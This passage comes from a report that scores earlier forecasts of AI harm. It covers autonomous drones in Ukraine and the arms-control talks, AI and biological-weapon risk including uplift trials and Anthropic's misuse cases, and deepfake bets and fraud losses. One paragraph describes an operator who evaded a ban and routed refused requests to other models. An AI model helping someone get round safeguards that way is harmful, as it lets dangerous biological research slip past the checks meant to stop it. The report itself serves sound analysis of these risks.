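The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but it doesn't show that software chose the target. A cruise missile can also follow stored terrain images to a fixed point, and the 2015 letter expressly excludes cruise missiles. The case for autonomy depends on the code, and the public account of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is at war with Russia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia confirmed the identity of the computers from photographs, but this doesn't establish what the computers did in flight. Meduza notes that the New York Times article shows the wreckage of two other drones, not the one that killed the three people.

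Still, this is much stronger evidence than a second-hand account or a photograph of wreckage. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

The steps in this incident are also easy to confuse. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) describes the drone as having "independently selected and struck a gas station". According to the investigators, people selected the station, software selected something in it, and the drone struck a wall.

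| Case | Area | Recognition | Selection | Final approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drone with lock-on | Person | Person | Person | Software |
| Libya, if STM is right | Person | Unclear | Person | Software |
| Libya, if the drones attacked autonomously | Person | Software | Software | Software |
| Test near Bakhmut | Person | Software | Software | Software |
| Zaporizhzhia | Person | Software | Software | Software |

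The last two rows differ in how much people decided, although they look identical. People picked one petrol station as the target in Zaporizhzhia, while near Bakhmut they picked a stretch of front and let the drones attack anything on it.

Together, the two cases justify the verdict "happened" for the feasibility prediction, both at its July 2025 deadline and now. Feasibility doesn't require regular use, and the type of computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone existed before the deadline. Ukrainian intelligence found the same type in a Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025. The verdict for July 2025 is less certain than the current one, because the only evidence of autonomous attacks on people before then is Kokhanovskyy's account and the disputed one from Libya.

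### Is there an arms race?

The prediction of an arms race was conditional on a major power pushing ahead with autonomous weapons, and the United States arguably met that condition. In August 2023 the Department of Defense announced the Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years and was openly a response to the size of China's forces. "Autonomous" often meant that these systems could navigate by themselves. American policy still requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate".

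Jamming drives the arms race in Ukraine because it gives both sides a reason to build drones that need no radio link. At first, this mostly didn't lead to autonomous targeting. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that both armies had trouble getting machine-learning drones to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and turned instead to drones controlled through fibre-optic cables. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone locking on to an armoured vehicle and then veering away at the last moment.

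By 2026 Russia and Ukraine were both trying AI-guided weapons again. Ukrainian officials say Russia has been testing AI-guided Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select targets by themselves. This appears to conflict with Ukraine's rules, which forbid AI to make the final choice of target. Officials have discussed relaxing those rules with defence companies, according to Tom's Hardware.

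Ganascia and colleagues complained that the 2015 letter uses "AI weapon" and "autonomous weapon" interchangeably, and the verdict on its predicted arms race depends on which is meant. By July 2025, a race in military AI was well under way, but a race in weapons that choose their own targets was not, since the armies with the strongest reason to build them had just turned to drones controlled by cable. That narrower race has now begun in limited form. Whether it was "virtually inevitable" is impossible to test, because we can't observe how events might have gone otherwise.

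Autonomous weapons are still little used. Meduza reports that armies use machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to a target that an operator has already chosen. Some of the wider use is defensive. *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026) reposts New York Times reporting that Ukraine had destroyed dozens of Russian drones with AI-driven systems. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, software has selected the targets in attacks that killed at least five people, including the three in Zaporizhzhia, but piloted drones kill far more than that on an ordinary day of the war.

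The true number could be higher, because an autonomous drone that sends back no video leaves little record even for the army that launched it. But a weapon as common as the Kalashnikov would be hard to hide. The prediction of cheap mass production therefore gets "did not happen" for July 2025 and "happened in limited form" now. Russia has put a computer costing a few hundred dollars into a drone it already mass-produces, but the self-targeting version is still experimental.

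Mass killing by drone swarms, as depicted in *Slaughterbots*, has not happened, though price is no longer much of an obstacle. If a small attack drone costs about $500 and its computer another $300, the $25 million mentioned by the film's salesman would buy about 31,000 of them. They would be much bigger and clumsier than the drones in the film, and many would miss. The largest reported attack of this kind used ten drones, which may not have coordinated with one another. Ukrainian units have used software that lets small groups of drones time their attacks together, but people approve the targets.

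There is also no documented case of terrorists using a drone that chose its own victims (see the previous section). There seems to be none of warlords doing so either, or of dictators using one against their own people. If Vladimir Putin counts as a despot, Zaporizhzhia can be said to have fulfilled, in limited form, the founders' warning about innocent populations. It did not fulfil the 2015 version, which was about dictators controlling their own population.

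### How the objections have held up

Ganascia, Tessier and Powers wrote the most detailed criticism of the 2015 letter. They doubted that autonomous weapons were feasible within a few years. They argued that software could recognise large objects such as tanks and airbases, but could not tell a fighter without a uniform from a civilian, or a child soldier from a child playing at war. If people can't make these distinctions from a photograph, they reasoned, nobody can label the examples a machine would need to learn them. They expected these difficulties to delay the feared weapons, "perhaps indefinitely".

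Ganascia and colleagues were right that software would have difficulty telling a soldier from a civilian, but wrong to assume that an army would wait until a machine could follow the laws of war. Neither the test near Bakhmut nor the strike in Zaporizhzhia required software to make that distinction. In the first, the drones reportedly attacked everything in a zone, and in the second, the software was looking for tanks of gas. Ganascia and colleagues also wrote that the example of quadcopters hunting people seemed "more fitting for the tabloid press", a judgment that looks wrong if Kokhanovskyy is telling the truth.

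Ganascia and colleagues also argued that the predicted arms race and autonomous weapons as cheap as Kalashnikovs could not both come true. If only major powers could afford to develop the weapons, poor countries and terrorists would not have them, just as only a few countries had acquired nuclear weapons. This argument depends on the expensive part of development being military, but a company that sells computers for robots had already paid for most of it. Ganascia and colleagues partly recognized this, since they noted that the civilian computer industry was ahead of the arms industry.

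They also wrongly described the 2012 U.S. directive as a ten-year moratorium. The directive sets rules for developing and fielding autonomous weapons but does not prohibit them.

Ganascia and colleagues' doubts about "dirty" uses have held up better, and nothing has contradicted them so far. The 2015 letter calls autonomous weapons "ideal" for assassination and for killing a particular ethnic group. They replied that nobody had shown these weapons would be more precise than existing ones, and that people who fight dirty wars may not care about precision anyway.

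Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, made a similar case against *Slaughterbots* in December 2017, arguing that the film relied on four doubtful assumptions: governments would mass-produce tiny drones for killing civilians, no defence would work, terrorists would get hold of military-grade weapons, and the terrorists could coordinate a huge attack. Nine years later, all four still look doubtful. Netting, the simplest defence he mentioned, now hangs over roads near the Ukrainian front, though many drones still get through.

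The technology journalist Evan Ackerman raised a different objection in July 2015. He thought a ban would fail because the technology was too cheap and too useful for civilian purposes to keep away from anyone who wanted it. Later events have supported this argument. Nvidia, for example, says that it doesn't sell the Jetson Orin in Russia and can't track where resellers send each one. Ackerman objected to the proposed ban, though, and his reasoning matches the letter's prediction that the weapons would be cheap.

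### No ban so far

Governments have never put the ban into effect. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states, agreed in December 2016 to begin formal discussions. Any member can block a decision. A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). An expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will then decide whether it should be binding.

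Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes overnight changes to the text. At about two in the morning, it said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons, as the British government had in 2015.

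Support for binding rules is nevertheless broad. Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states in favour in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" such an instrument. The Swiss chair of the conference defended the outcome as a significant step forward. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who had helped to organise the 2015 letter, called it "an empty agreement".

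The predictions are easier to score because governments have not agreed on a treaty. The campaigners were describing what would happen without a ban, so a ban can't explain the absence of swarms and terrorist attacks. At most, the campaign may have made some armies more reluctant to use autonomous weapons, as Ukraine's rules on final targeting perhaps suggest.

### Verdicts

"Not yet due" means that the deadline verdict is "cannot be resolved" for now.

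| Prediction | Deadline | Deadline verdict | Present verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 letter: autonomous weapons are feasible | July 2025 | Happened | Happened |
| 2015 letter: arms race in AI weapons of any kind | July 2025 | Happened | Happened |
| 2015 letter: arms race in weapons that choose their own targets | July 2025 | Did not happen | Happened in limited form |
| 2015 letter: cheap mass production | July 2025 | Did not happen | Happened in limited form |
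| 2015 letter: use by terrorists, warlords or dictators against their own people | July 2025 | Did not happen | Did not happen |
| 2017 letter: war on a new scale, too fast for people to follow | August 2027 | Not yet due | Did not happen |
| 2017 letter: despots or terrorists attack civilians | August 2027 | Happened in limited form | Happened in limited form |
| 2017 letter: hackers turn the weapons | August 2027 | Not yet due | Did not happen |
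| *Slaughterbots*: mass killing by swarms | November 2027 | Not yet due | Did not happen |

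## Risk assessments of AI and biological weapons

Between 2018 and 2020, specialists who wrote about AI and biological weapons mostly described what might become possible and seldom said when. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, by contrast, gave at least one rough timeframe, "within years, not decades". The best-known dated prediction about biology came from a 2017 bet between two famous academics, and it wasn't about AI.

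### What the assessments said about timing

The US Department of Defense asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to assess how people might misuse synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. One of the department's three main questions was about the "time frames" in which dangers would develop. The National Academies committee wrote in *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) that it was "impossible to predict precisely when" the relevant technical advances might occur.

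The committee instead ranked 12 possible misuses by how much concern they deserved "at present". It also listed the obstacles to most of them and the scientific advances that could remove those obstacles. This is more useful than a vague date because readers can watch for those advances. For example, the committee ranked creating new pathogens near the bottom, partly because scientists knew too little about what makes a new virus viable. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) notes that AI models have since helped to generate new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, which raised concerns about viruses that could cause a pandemic. This is roughly the kind of warning sign the committee had in mind, although nobody has been harmed.

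Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin (2019) addressed AI directly in *Bio Plus X*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They described three dangers: weapons that harm only people with particular genes or medical histories, easier development of dangerous pathogens, and theft of genetic and health data. They wrote that the targeted weapons "may not represent an urgent or major risk", since most people who want to kill a particular person would choose a gun or poison. They thought AI could make pathogens easier to develop, "at least theoretically".

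The only rough time frame in their chapter on AI concerns medicine. Brockmann and colleagues wrote that gene therapies and gene editing "might not benefit patients for a decade". British regulators approved the first treatment based on the gene-editing tool CRISPR in November 2023, less than five years later. That estimate was too cautious, but the warnings about weapons can't be checked in a similar way because they have no time frame.

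In *The new geopolitics of converging risks*, a report for the United Nations University, Pauwels (2019) presented scenarios of how AI might combine with biotechnology and other fields. In its summary of the report, the university wrote that "we are entering an era" of new opportunities and threats. A few months earlier, in an article published by the United Nations (2018), Pauwels had written that such combinations pose "unprecedented risks to global security". Neither statement predicts a specific event, so neither can be tested as a forecast.

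*Assessing the risks posed by the convergence of artificial intelligence and biotechnology* (O'Brien and Nelson, 2020) compared three existing methods of assessing these risks and proposed a hybrid. Its abstract refers to "current and emerging risks" but gives no dates or probabilities.

Because these predictions are vague and undated, almost nothing could prove them wrong. There were good reasons to leave out dates, since a government can decide which technologies to monitor without knowing the year of an attack, and an invented date would have added only false precision. Recent publications are no more specific. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, says the risks of combining AI agents with biological software "may become more significant". The American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, quoted in Anthropic's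 *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, says biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats".

### A bet with a deadline

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker made a bet on the website Long Bets. Rees predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. By bioerror, he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. He argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe, and he worried about lone individuals as well as terrorist groups. Pinker replied that people overestimate the probability of disasters that are easy to imagine.

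The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, explained that the loser would give $400 to charity. At even stakes, the bet favours Rees only if his chance of winning is above 50%. That is equivalent to about 21% a year over three years or 16% a year over four, which is very high for an event with no undisputed precedent. The closest candidate may be the 1977 flu pandemic, which killed about 700,000 people and which many virologists suspect began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial. Rees may have cared more about publicising the danger than about the odds.

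About 1.3 million people with confirmed Covid-19 infections died in the second half of 2020 alone, so the dispute was over the cause, not the number of casualties. Rees should win if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, which would make the pandemic a bioerror, and Pinker should win if people caught it from animals through ordinary trade.

UnHerd reported around mid-2021 that the bet had expired but remained unsettled. In The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, Ridley expected Rees to pay and thought this would be the wrong result. Later investigations did not establish the origin of Covid-19. In January 2025, the CIA said with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely. That June, expert advisers to the World Health Organization said the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that they could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not shared the necessary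 information.

The verdict on bioerror is therefore "cannot be resolved", even though Rees and Pinker specified a number, a date and a type of event. The verdict on bioterror is "did not happen", because there is no good evidence of a deliberate release, and American intelligence agencies agreed in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon.

Predictions of an AI-enabled outbreak could be even harder to score. Investigators would have to show that someone had released a pathogen and that AI had helped, and the only evidence of AI's role might be in a company's chat logs or on the attacker's own computer. A bet on the number of deaths alone would be easy to settle, but it would also count deaths from natural pandemics.

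### From information to harm

A biological attack requires intent, knowledge, materials, laboratory skill and a means of release. The National Academies grouped similar considerations under four headings: how usable the technology is, how well the product would work as a weapon, what resources the attacker needs, and how far defenders could prevent or limit the damage.

Of these requirements, AI seemed most likely to affect knowledge. Brockmann and colleagues thought that machine learning might help someone work out how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but that the person would still need a facility and considerable expertise to produce it. They thought robots had more potential than AI software to help with physical laboratory work.

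Past attacks suggest that these assessments were right to stress expertise. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, attempted several biological attacks in the 1990s and apparently harmed nobody with them. According to the FBI, a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

How much AI raises the risk of a biological attack depends on which steps it makes easier, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a determined attacker has a 20% chance of acquiring the knowledge, a 20% chance of obtaining the materials, a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 20% chance of releasing the result effectively. If each figure assumes success at the previous steps, the chance of an attack is 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. AI that supplied all the knowledge would raise this to 0.4%. AI that doubled the chance of success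 at every step would raise it to about 1.3%, so modest help at every step could add more risk than complete help with knowledge alone.

According to Anthropic, a sufficiently advanced AI model might help more than a website because it could answer questions when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong and supply practical knowledge that scientists normally learn from colleagues. Obtaining materials is a separate obstacle, but Harvard's Belfer Center notes that American rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA do not bind the whole private market.

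### Experiments with novices

Experiments can test whether AI helps people who lack expertise. The first large ones concerned planning. In January 2024, the think tank RAND reported that teams planning fictional biological attacks did not produce significantly better plans with a language model and the internet than with the internet alone. The same month, OpenAI published an experiment that randomly assigned 50 biology experts and 50 students to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. With GPT-4, accuracy was an average of 0.88 points out of 10 higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

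Stronger models made a much larger difference to written work. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it asked small groups of people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. In early 2026, researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio reported that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology questions relevant to misuse as novices without them. The novices with language models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

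Physical laboratory work has so far given a different result. In summer 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that represented the work of producing a virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at the task where AI users had the largest lead | 68.8% | 55.3% |

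Neither difference was statistically significant, but only about nine people completed the sequence, which is too few to show that AI makes no difference. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. AI users did better on four of the five tasks. The researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means that AI reduced the chance of success.

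Together, these experiments suggest that AI helps novices far more with knowledge than with laboratory skill, as SIPRI's assessment implied. The National Academies revisited the subject in 2025 and still considered it an open question whether AI lowers the barriers to creating a biological threat.

The laboratory trial also tested models that are now more than a year old. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer offer that assurance about its current models.

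### Five cases from Anthropic

The same publication describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence about its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making a virus more dangerous, with work planned at a military institute | Edited research documents at a later stage | Blocked requests for help with a grant application |
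| Experiments on a flu virus with pandemic potential | Gave mostly clerical help with planning and analysis over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Allowed it |
| Animal venoms as a source of medicines | Helped to build software for designing new molecules | Largely allowed it |
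| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Helped to write progress reports that left the toxins' identities vague | Largely allowed it |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people intended harm. All five projects were "dual-use", meaning the work could serve medicine or public health as well as weapons. For example, someone who learns how a virus evades the immune system could use that knowledge to weaken the virus or strengthen it. Even the scientists may not know the purpose of their work. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their research was basic or defensive.

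Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. It describes most as "ordinary civilian science" and doesn't say how many of the rest caused concern.

Nobody outside Anthropic can properly check the cases, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies should offer advanced biological capabilities only to approved users. But the account includes facts that are embarrassing for Anthropic. The platform in the first case served dozens of researchers, and its operator regained access within days of a ban. The operator then used code that Claude had largely written to make the platform send other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse.

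The people in these cases were trained scientists, several of them in state-backed programmes, and some apparently had access to advanced laboratories, so they already had much of what a novice lacks. Anthropic had designed its biological safeguards mainly to keep novices from making known weapons, so the work on venoms and toxins went ahead almost unhindered. The cases show that experts want AI's help with sensitive research and will evade restrictions to get it. None of the cases involved an attack or an injury, and Anthropic says they are not evidence of an imminent threat.

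### Were the warnings premature?

No AI-enabled biological attack appears to have been publicly confirmed as of December 2026, and in the second half of that year people who follow the subject were still writing about one as a future danger. *A convergence of biological risks* (Axios, August 2026) argues that advances in AI and several other trends are raising the risk of a lethal human-made pathogen, and adds that experts hotly debate how large the risk is. A large attack would be hard to overlook, though people might dispute its cause for years, as they have with Covid-19. A failed attempt or a secret state programme could easily remain unknown.

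The main argument for calling the warnings premature is that AI was not capable enough at the time. If Anthropic's 2025 models were still too weak to help a sophisticated user meaningfully, the language models of 2018 to 2020 were far too weak. Specialised biological software was more advanced, but using it required expertise. Anyone who read "unprecedented risks to global security" as a description of 2018 was therefore misled about how soon the danger would come.

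In defence of the warnings, they mostly described a rare event, and several years without one are to be expected even if the danger is serious. They also included advice on what to monitor, which governments need before a technology becomes dangerous. The most plausible part of the argument was that AI would make specialist knowledge much easier to obtain, and it has since done so.

The second view fits SIPRI's assessment better than it fits Pauwels's language. Brockmann and colleagues warned readers not to exaggerate the effect of AI and said expertise remained a barrier for most actors. The laboratory trial suggests this was still true in 2025. But they took little risk of being wrong, because they did not predict when the barrier would fall. Rees took a much larger risk, and he was wrong unless Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

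The table omits the National Academies and O'Brien and Nelson because they assessed how to rank or measure concern and did not forecast an AI-enabled event. The deadlines for SIPRI and Pauwels come from the ten-year rule.

| Prediction | Deadline | Deadline verdict | Present verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees: a million casualties from bioterror (no AI specified) | June 2021 | Did not happen | Did not happen |
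| Rees: a million casualties from bioerror (no AI specified) | June 2021 | Cannot be resolved | Cannot be resolved |
| SIPRI: AI could help someone develop a biological weapon | March 2029 | Not yet due | Did not happen |
| SIPRI: AI could enable weapons that harm only chosen people | March 2029 | Not yet due | Did not happen |
| Pauwels: AI combined with other technologies poses "unprecedented risks" | December 2028 | Cannot be resolved | Cannot be resolved |

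## Bets and published figures on deepfakes

Rees and Pinker's bet on biology is still unsettled because nobody has established where Covid-19 came from. A smaller bet about deepfakes, made in June 2018, was much easier to settle.

### The 2018 wager

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, and others bet that by the end of 2018 a deepfake video about a political candidate would get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. Tim Hwang, who directed an AI ethics programme at Harvard and MIT, bet against them. The stakes were Manhattan cocktails for the "yes" side and tiki drinks for the "no" side, according to Climateer Investing's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), a repost of part of an IEEE Spectrum article.

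The case for "yes" was good. In December 2017 someone calling themselves "DeepFakes" had shown how to put celebrities' faces on pornographic actors, and Stanford researchers had since produced some of the most realistic fake videos yet. The American midterm elections were less than five months away. Hwang himself thought it seemed "so obvious" that people would have a financial interest in using the technology. But he had doubts because nobody seemed to have used it in politics, and he asked, "why haven't we seen it yet?" The tools had been available for half a year without causing a scandal, so perhaps a political deepfake was harder to make, or less useful, than it looked.

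Hwang won the bet. In December 2018, he wrote in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them* that deepfakes "did not make an appearance" in the midterms. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected the vote.

*Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, covered almost the same event. Its 81 forecasters put the chance at 20%, which gives a Brier score of 0.04. At roughly even stakes, betting "yes" made sense only for someone who put the chance above 50%, a forecast that would have scored worse than 0.25. But people may bet a cocktail for fun on something they think unlikely.

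### What 2 million views leaves out

The wager is the best-specified prediction of AI harm from these years. It had an event, a number, a deadline and an opponent with a reason to check the result. Gartner's 30% prediction also had a number and a deadline, but nobody knew which attacks to count.

Some details of the wager were still unclear, such as whether to add up the views of separate copies. A parody its maker labelled as fake needs no debunking, so it might have met the wager's terms without fooling anyone.

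A bigger problem is that views are a poor measure of harm. A fake phone call has no views, and a video that reaches 50,000 voters in a close district could matter more than one that amuses 2 million people abroad. A false video can also do damage even when people know it is fake. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which politicians' reputations suffered although most viewers recognised the deception.

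The wager also excluded fakes made without AI. In May 2019 someone slowed down a video of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, to make her sound drunk, and one copy on Facebook soon passed 2 million views.

A real video can also do harm if people think it is fake. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (Meneses, 2021) mentions a video of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, who had been out of sight for months. Soldiers reportedly believed the video was fake and attempted a coup in January 2019, but the president later confirmed it was real.

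### The 2018 and 2020 American elections

The best-known misleading video around the 2018 midterms needed only ordinary editing. Sarah Sanders, the White House press secretary, tweeted footage of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta with an intern. Someone had apparently sped up his arm movements, making him look aggressive towards her. The White House used the video to justify suspending his press pass.

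Warnings about 2020 were more numerous and more dramatic, and Meneses lists eleven of them. Senator Marco Rubio said that threatening the United States now required only "the ability to produce a very realistic fake video", and Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, described a "nightmarish" scenario for the campaign. Most of the warnings used the word "could", but the law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney wrote in 2019 that well-timed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later".

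A few people forecast the opposite. About a year before the 2020 election, the security company Nisos wrote that it did not expect widespread use of deepfakes in disinformation campaigns, including in that election. Hwang had already said in December 2018 that he was betting that deepfakes would not make a significant appearance in 2020.

Nisos and Hwang were right. An article quoted on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described deepfakes' role in the campaign as "little more than a cameo". The most prominent examples were two advertisements that the advocacy group RepresentUs released as a warning, in which Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un appeared to tell Americans that they were ruining their own democracy. Fortune (2020) reports that the advertising agency had to cast actors with builds similar to the two leaders' and had trouble finding enough footage of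 Kim.

Politicians were meanwhile sharing cruder fakes. *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare* (Hwang and Watts, 2020) gives two examples from 30 August 2020. Steve Scalise, a senior Republican in the House, shared a video edited to misrepresent Joe Biden's views on police funding, and the White House social media director tweeted one that made Biden appear to fall asleep during an interview.

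Meneses argues that the warnings helped prevent the harm. Facebook and Twitter adopted rules against deceptive deepfakes in early 2020, California and Texas passed laws, and the public became more alert. This is possible, but there were no deepfakes in the 2018 midterms either, before any of these rules existed. Detection was also poor, with the winning program in a Facebook contest missing more than a third of the test deepfakes.

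A more convincing explanation from Meneses is that deepfakes took effort and simpler lies worked. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, made a similar point when he told MPR News (2020) that "it turns out the slingshot works".

Hwang's forecast was better than some of his reasoning for it. Lawfare's *All's Clear for Deepfakes* criticised him for arguing that detection would improve as deepfakes multiplied and that the large platforms would remove them. He had also written in 2018 that deepfakes would "not be a threat in the near future". That was true of American elections but not of fraud, as a 2019 case showed.

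### Elections since 2023

Deceptive deepfakes did appear in later elections. Two days before Slovakia's vote in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which a party leader, Michal Šimečka, seemed to discuss rigging it. His party lost a close race. Nobody can tell whether the recording changed the result, so this case doesn't settle Citron and Chesney's prediction.

In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls, arranged by a Democratic consultant, in which a clone of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet* cites state officials who saw no effect on turnout, which was the highest in years. High turnout is weak evidence that the calls had no effect, because it might have been slightly higher without them. The article's broader finding that AI fakes did not significantly disrupt the Taiwanese,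 Indian, British and French elections is harder to dispute.

The wager's event probably happened in July 2024, more than five years late. Elon Musk shared a video in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy, and the post got more than 100 million views. The video's maker had labelled it a parody, but Musk's post left out the label. The video counts because the wager was about the number of views, not whether viewers believed it.

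A deepfake of Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, was more clearly deceptive, though it fits the wager less clearly. DFRLab's *Deepfake video of Canadian Prime Minister reaches millions on TikTok, X* (2025) traces the video to just before the April 2025 election, but it resurfaced afterwards, when Carney was no longer a candidate. Influencers kept repeating its claims after fact-checkers debunked it.

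In October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential election days before the vote. People had feared something very similar in 2019, but Connolly won easily.

Experiments help explain the small effects. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made deepfakes with a professional actor and found them about as credible as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. So a propagandist who can already write a false story gains little by turning it into a deepfake. Participants often mistook a real video for a deepfake when it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

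Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026) reports that some American campaigns made growing use of cartoonish videos, openly labelled as AI, in the run-up to the 2026 midterms. Resemble AI sells deepfake detection, so it had little reason to play down convincing fakes. Semafor's *Paid actors, AI writing* describes a business that hired real people to read scripts about politicians on YouTube, written with the help of AI. One video got more than 474,000 views.

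### Forrester's $250 million

Forrester published the most specific forecast of financial harm in October 2019, writing in *Predictions 2020* that "costs associated with deepfake scams will exceed $250 million in 2020". Its *Singapore Predictions 2020* adds that this was a global figure for businesses.

Forrester cited only one crime as evidence, a $243,000 fraud that it attributed to "natural language generation", a technology for writing text. Bateman (2020) instead writes in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* that criminals apparently cloned the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded a British subordinate to transfer the money. To reach $250 million, criminals would have needed more than a thousand frauds of that size in 2020, or about 20 a week.

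Forrester later gave itself a D, meaning "too early", and called the prediction a "moonshot" that was hard to confirm. The grade was generous, because nobody could know then that the losses would come later.

In the largest known case from 2020, which came to light the following year, criminals used a cloned voice to help persuade a manager in Hong Kong to transfer $35 million, or 14% of Forrester's total. The deadline verdict is "happened in limited form". Unreported frauds may have added to the losses, but there is no good reason to think they added over $200 million.

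### Fraud by cloned voice and video

Bateman's paper, published by the Carnegie Endowment in July 2020, is a more careful forecast. He described the financial threat from AI-made media as low at the time and set out ten ways it might grow. He thought deepfakes could seriously hurt individual people and companies but would not threaten the stability of the global financial system.

Events have mostly supported this. Bateman suggested that criminals might use deepfakes in video calls, where poor picture quality would hide the flaws. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the other participants were fake. The police thought the criminals had prepared the footage before the call. Bateman also imagined a fake recording that would cause a brief market crash. In May 2023 an apparently AI-generated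 picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a small fall in American share prices, which recovered within minutes.

He underestimated the use of deepfakes in cheap, mass-market fraud. He wrote that they would be "neither feasible nor profitable" for indiscriminate scams on grandparents, but voice cloning soon needed only a few seconds of audio, and criminals now use it in such scams.

Bateman also thought public channels offered good opportunities to detect fakes because platforms monitor them. DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024) describes a fake Musk promoting a cryptocurrency scam on YouTube for more than seven hours. The researchers found it because YouTube's own algorithm recommended it to one of them.

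The total cost is hard to measure. American loss figures usually start with complaints, in which victims tell the FBI or the Federal Trade Commission how much they lost. Bateman cites the agencies' 2019 figures of $667 million for impostor scams, $107 million for online extortion, and over $1.7 billion for frauds in which criminals pose as a company's bosses, suppliers or employees. The agencies sort these losses by type of scheme, so the figures don't show what share involved AI. Victims may mistake a good mimic for a cloned voice or fail to suspect a cloned voice when they hear one, and many don't report the crime at all.

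Other figures come from companies that sell protection against deepfakes. BitMind (2026), which sells detection, puts North American losses at more than $200 million in the first quarter of 2025. This matches a figure that Resemble AI compiled from publicly reported incidents. Such totals leave out unreported frauds, rely on the loss amounts reported in the press, and depend heavily on a few large cases. One fraud the size of Arup's would make up an eighth of that quarter's total.

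Even if the true figure were a third of BitMind's, losses over a full year at that rate would exceed $250 million. The current verdict on Forrester's forecast is therefore "happened", though with less confidence if only businesses' losses count.

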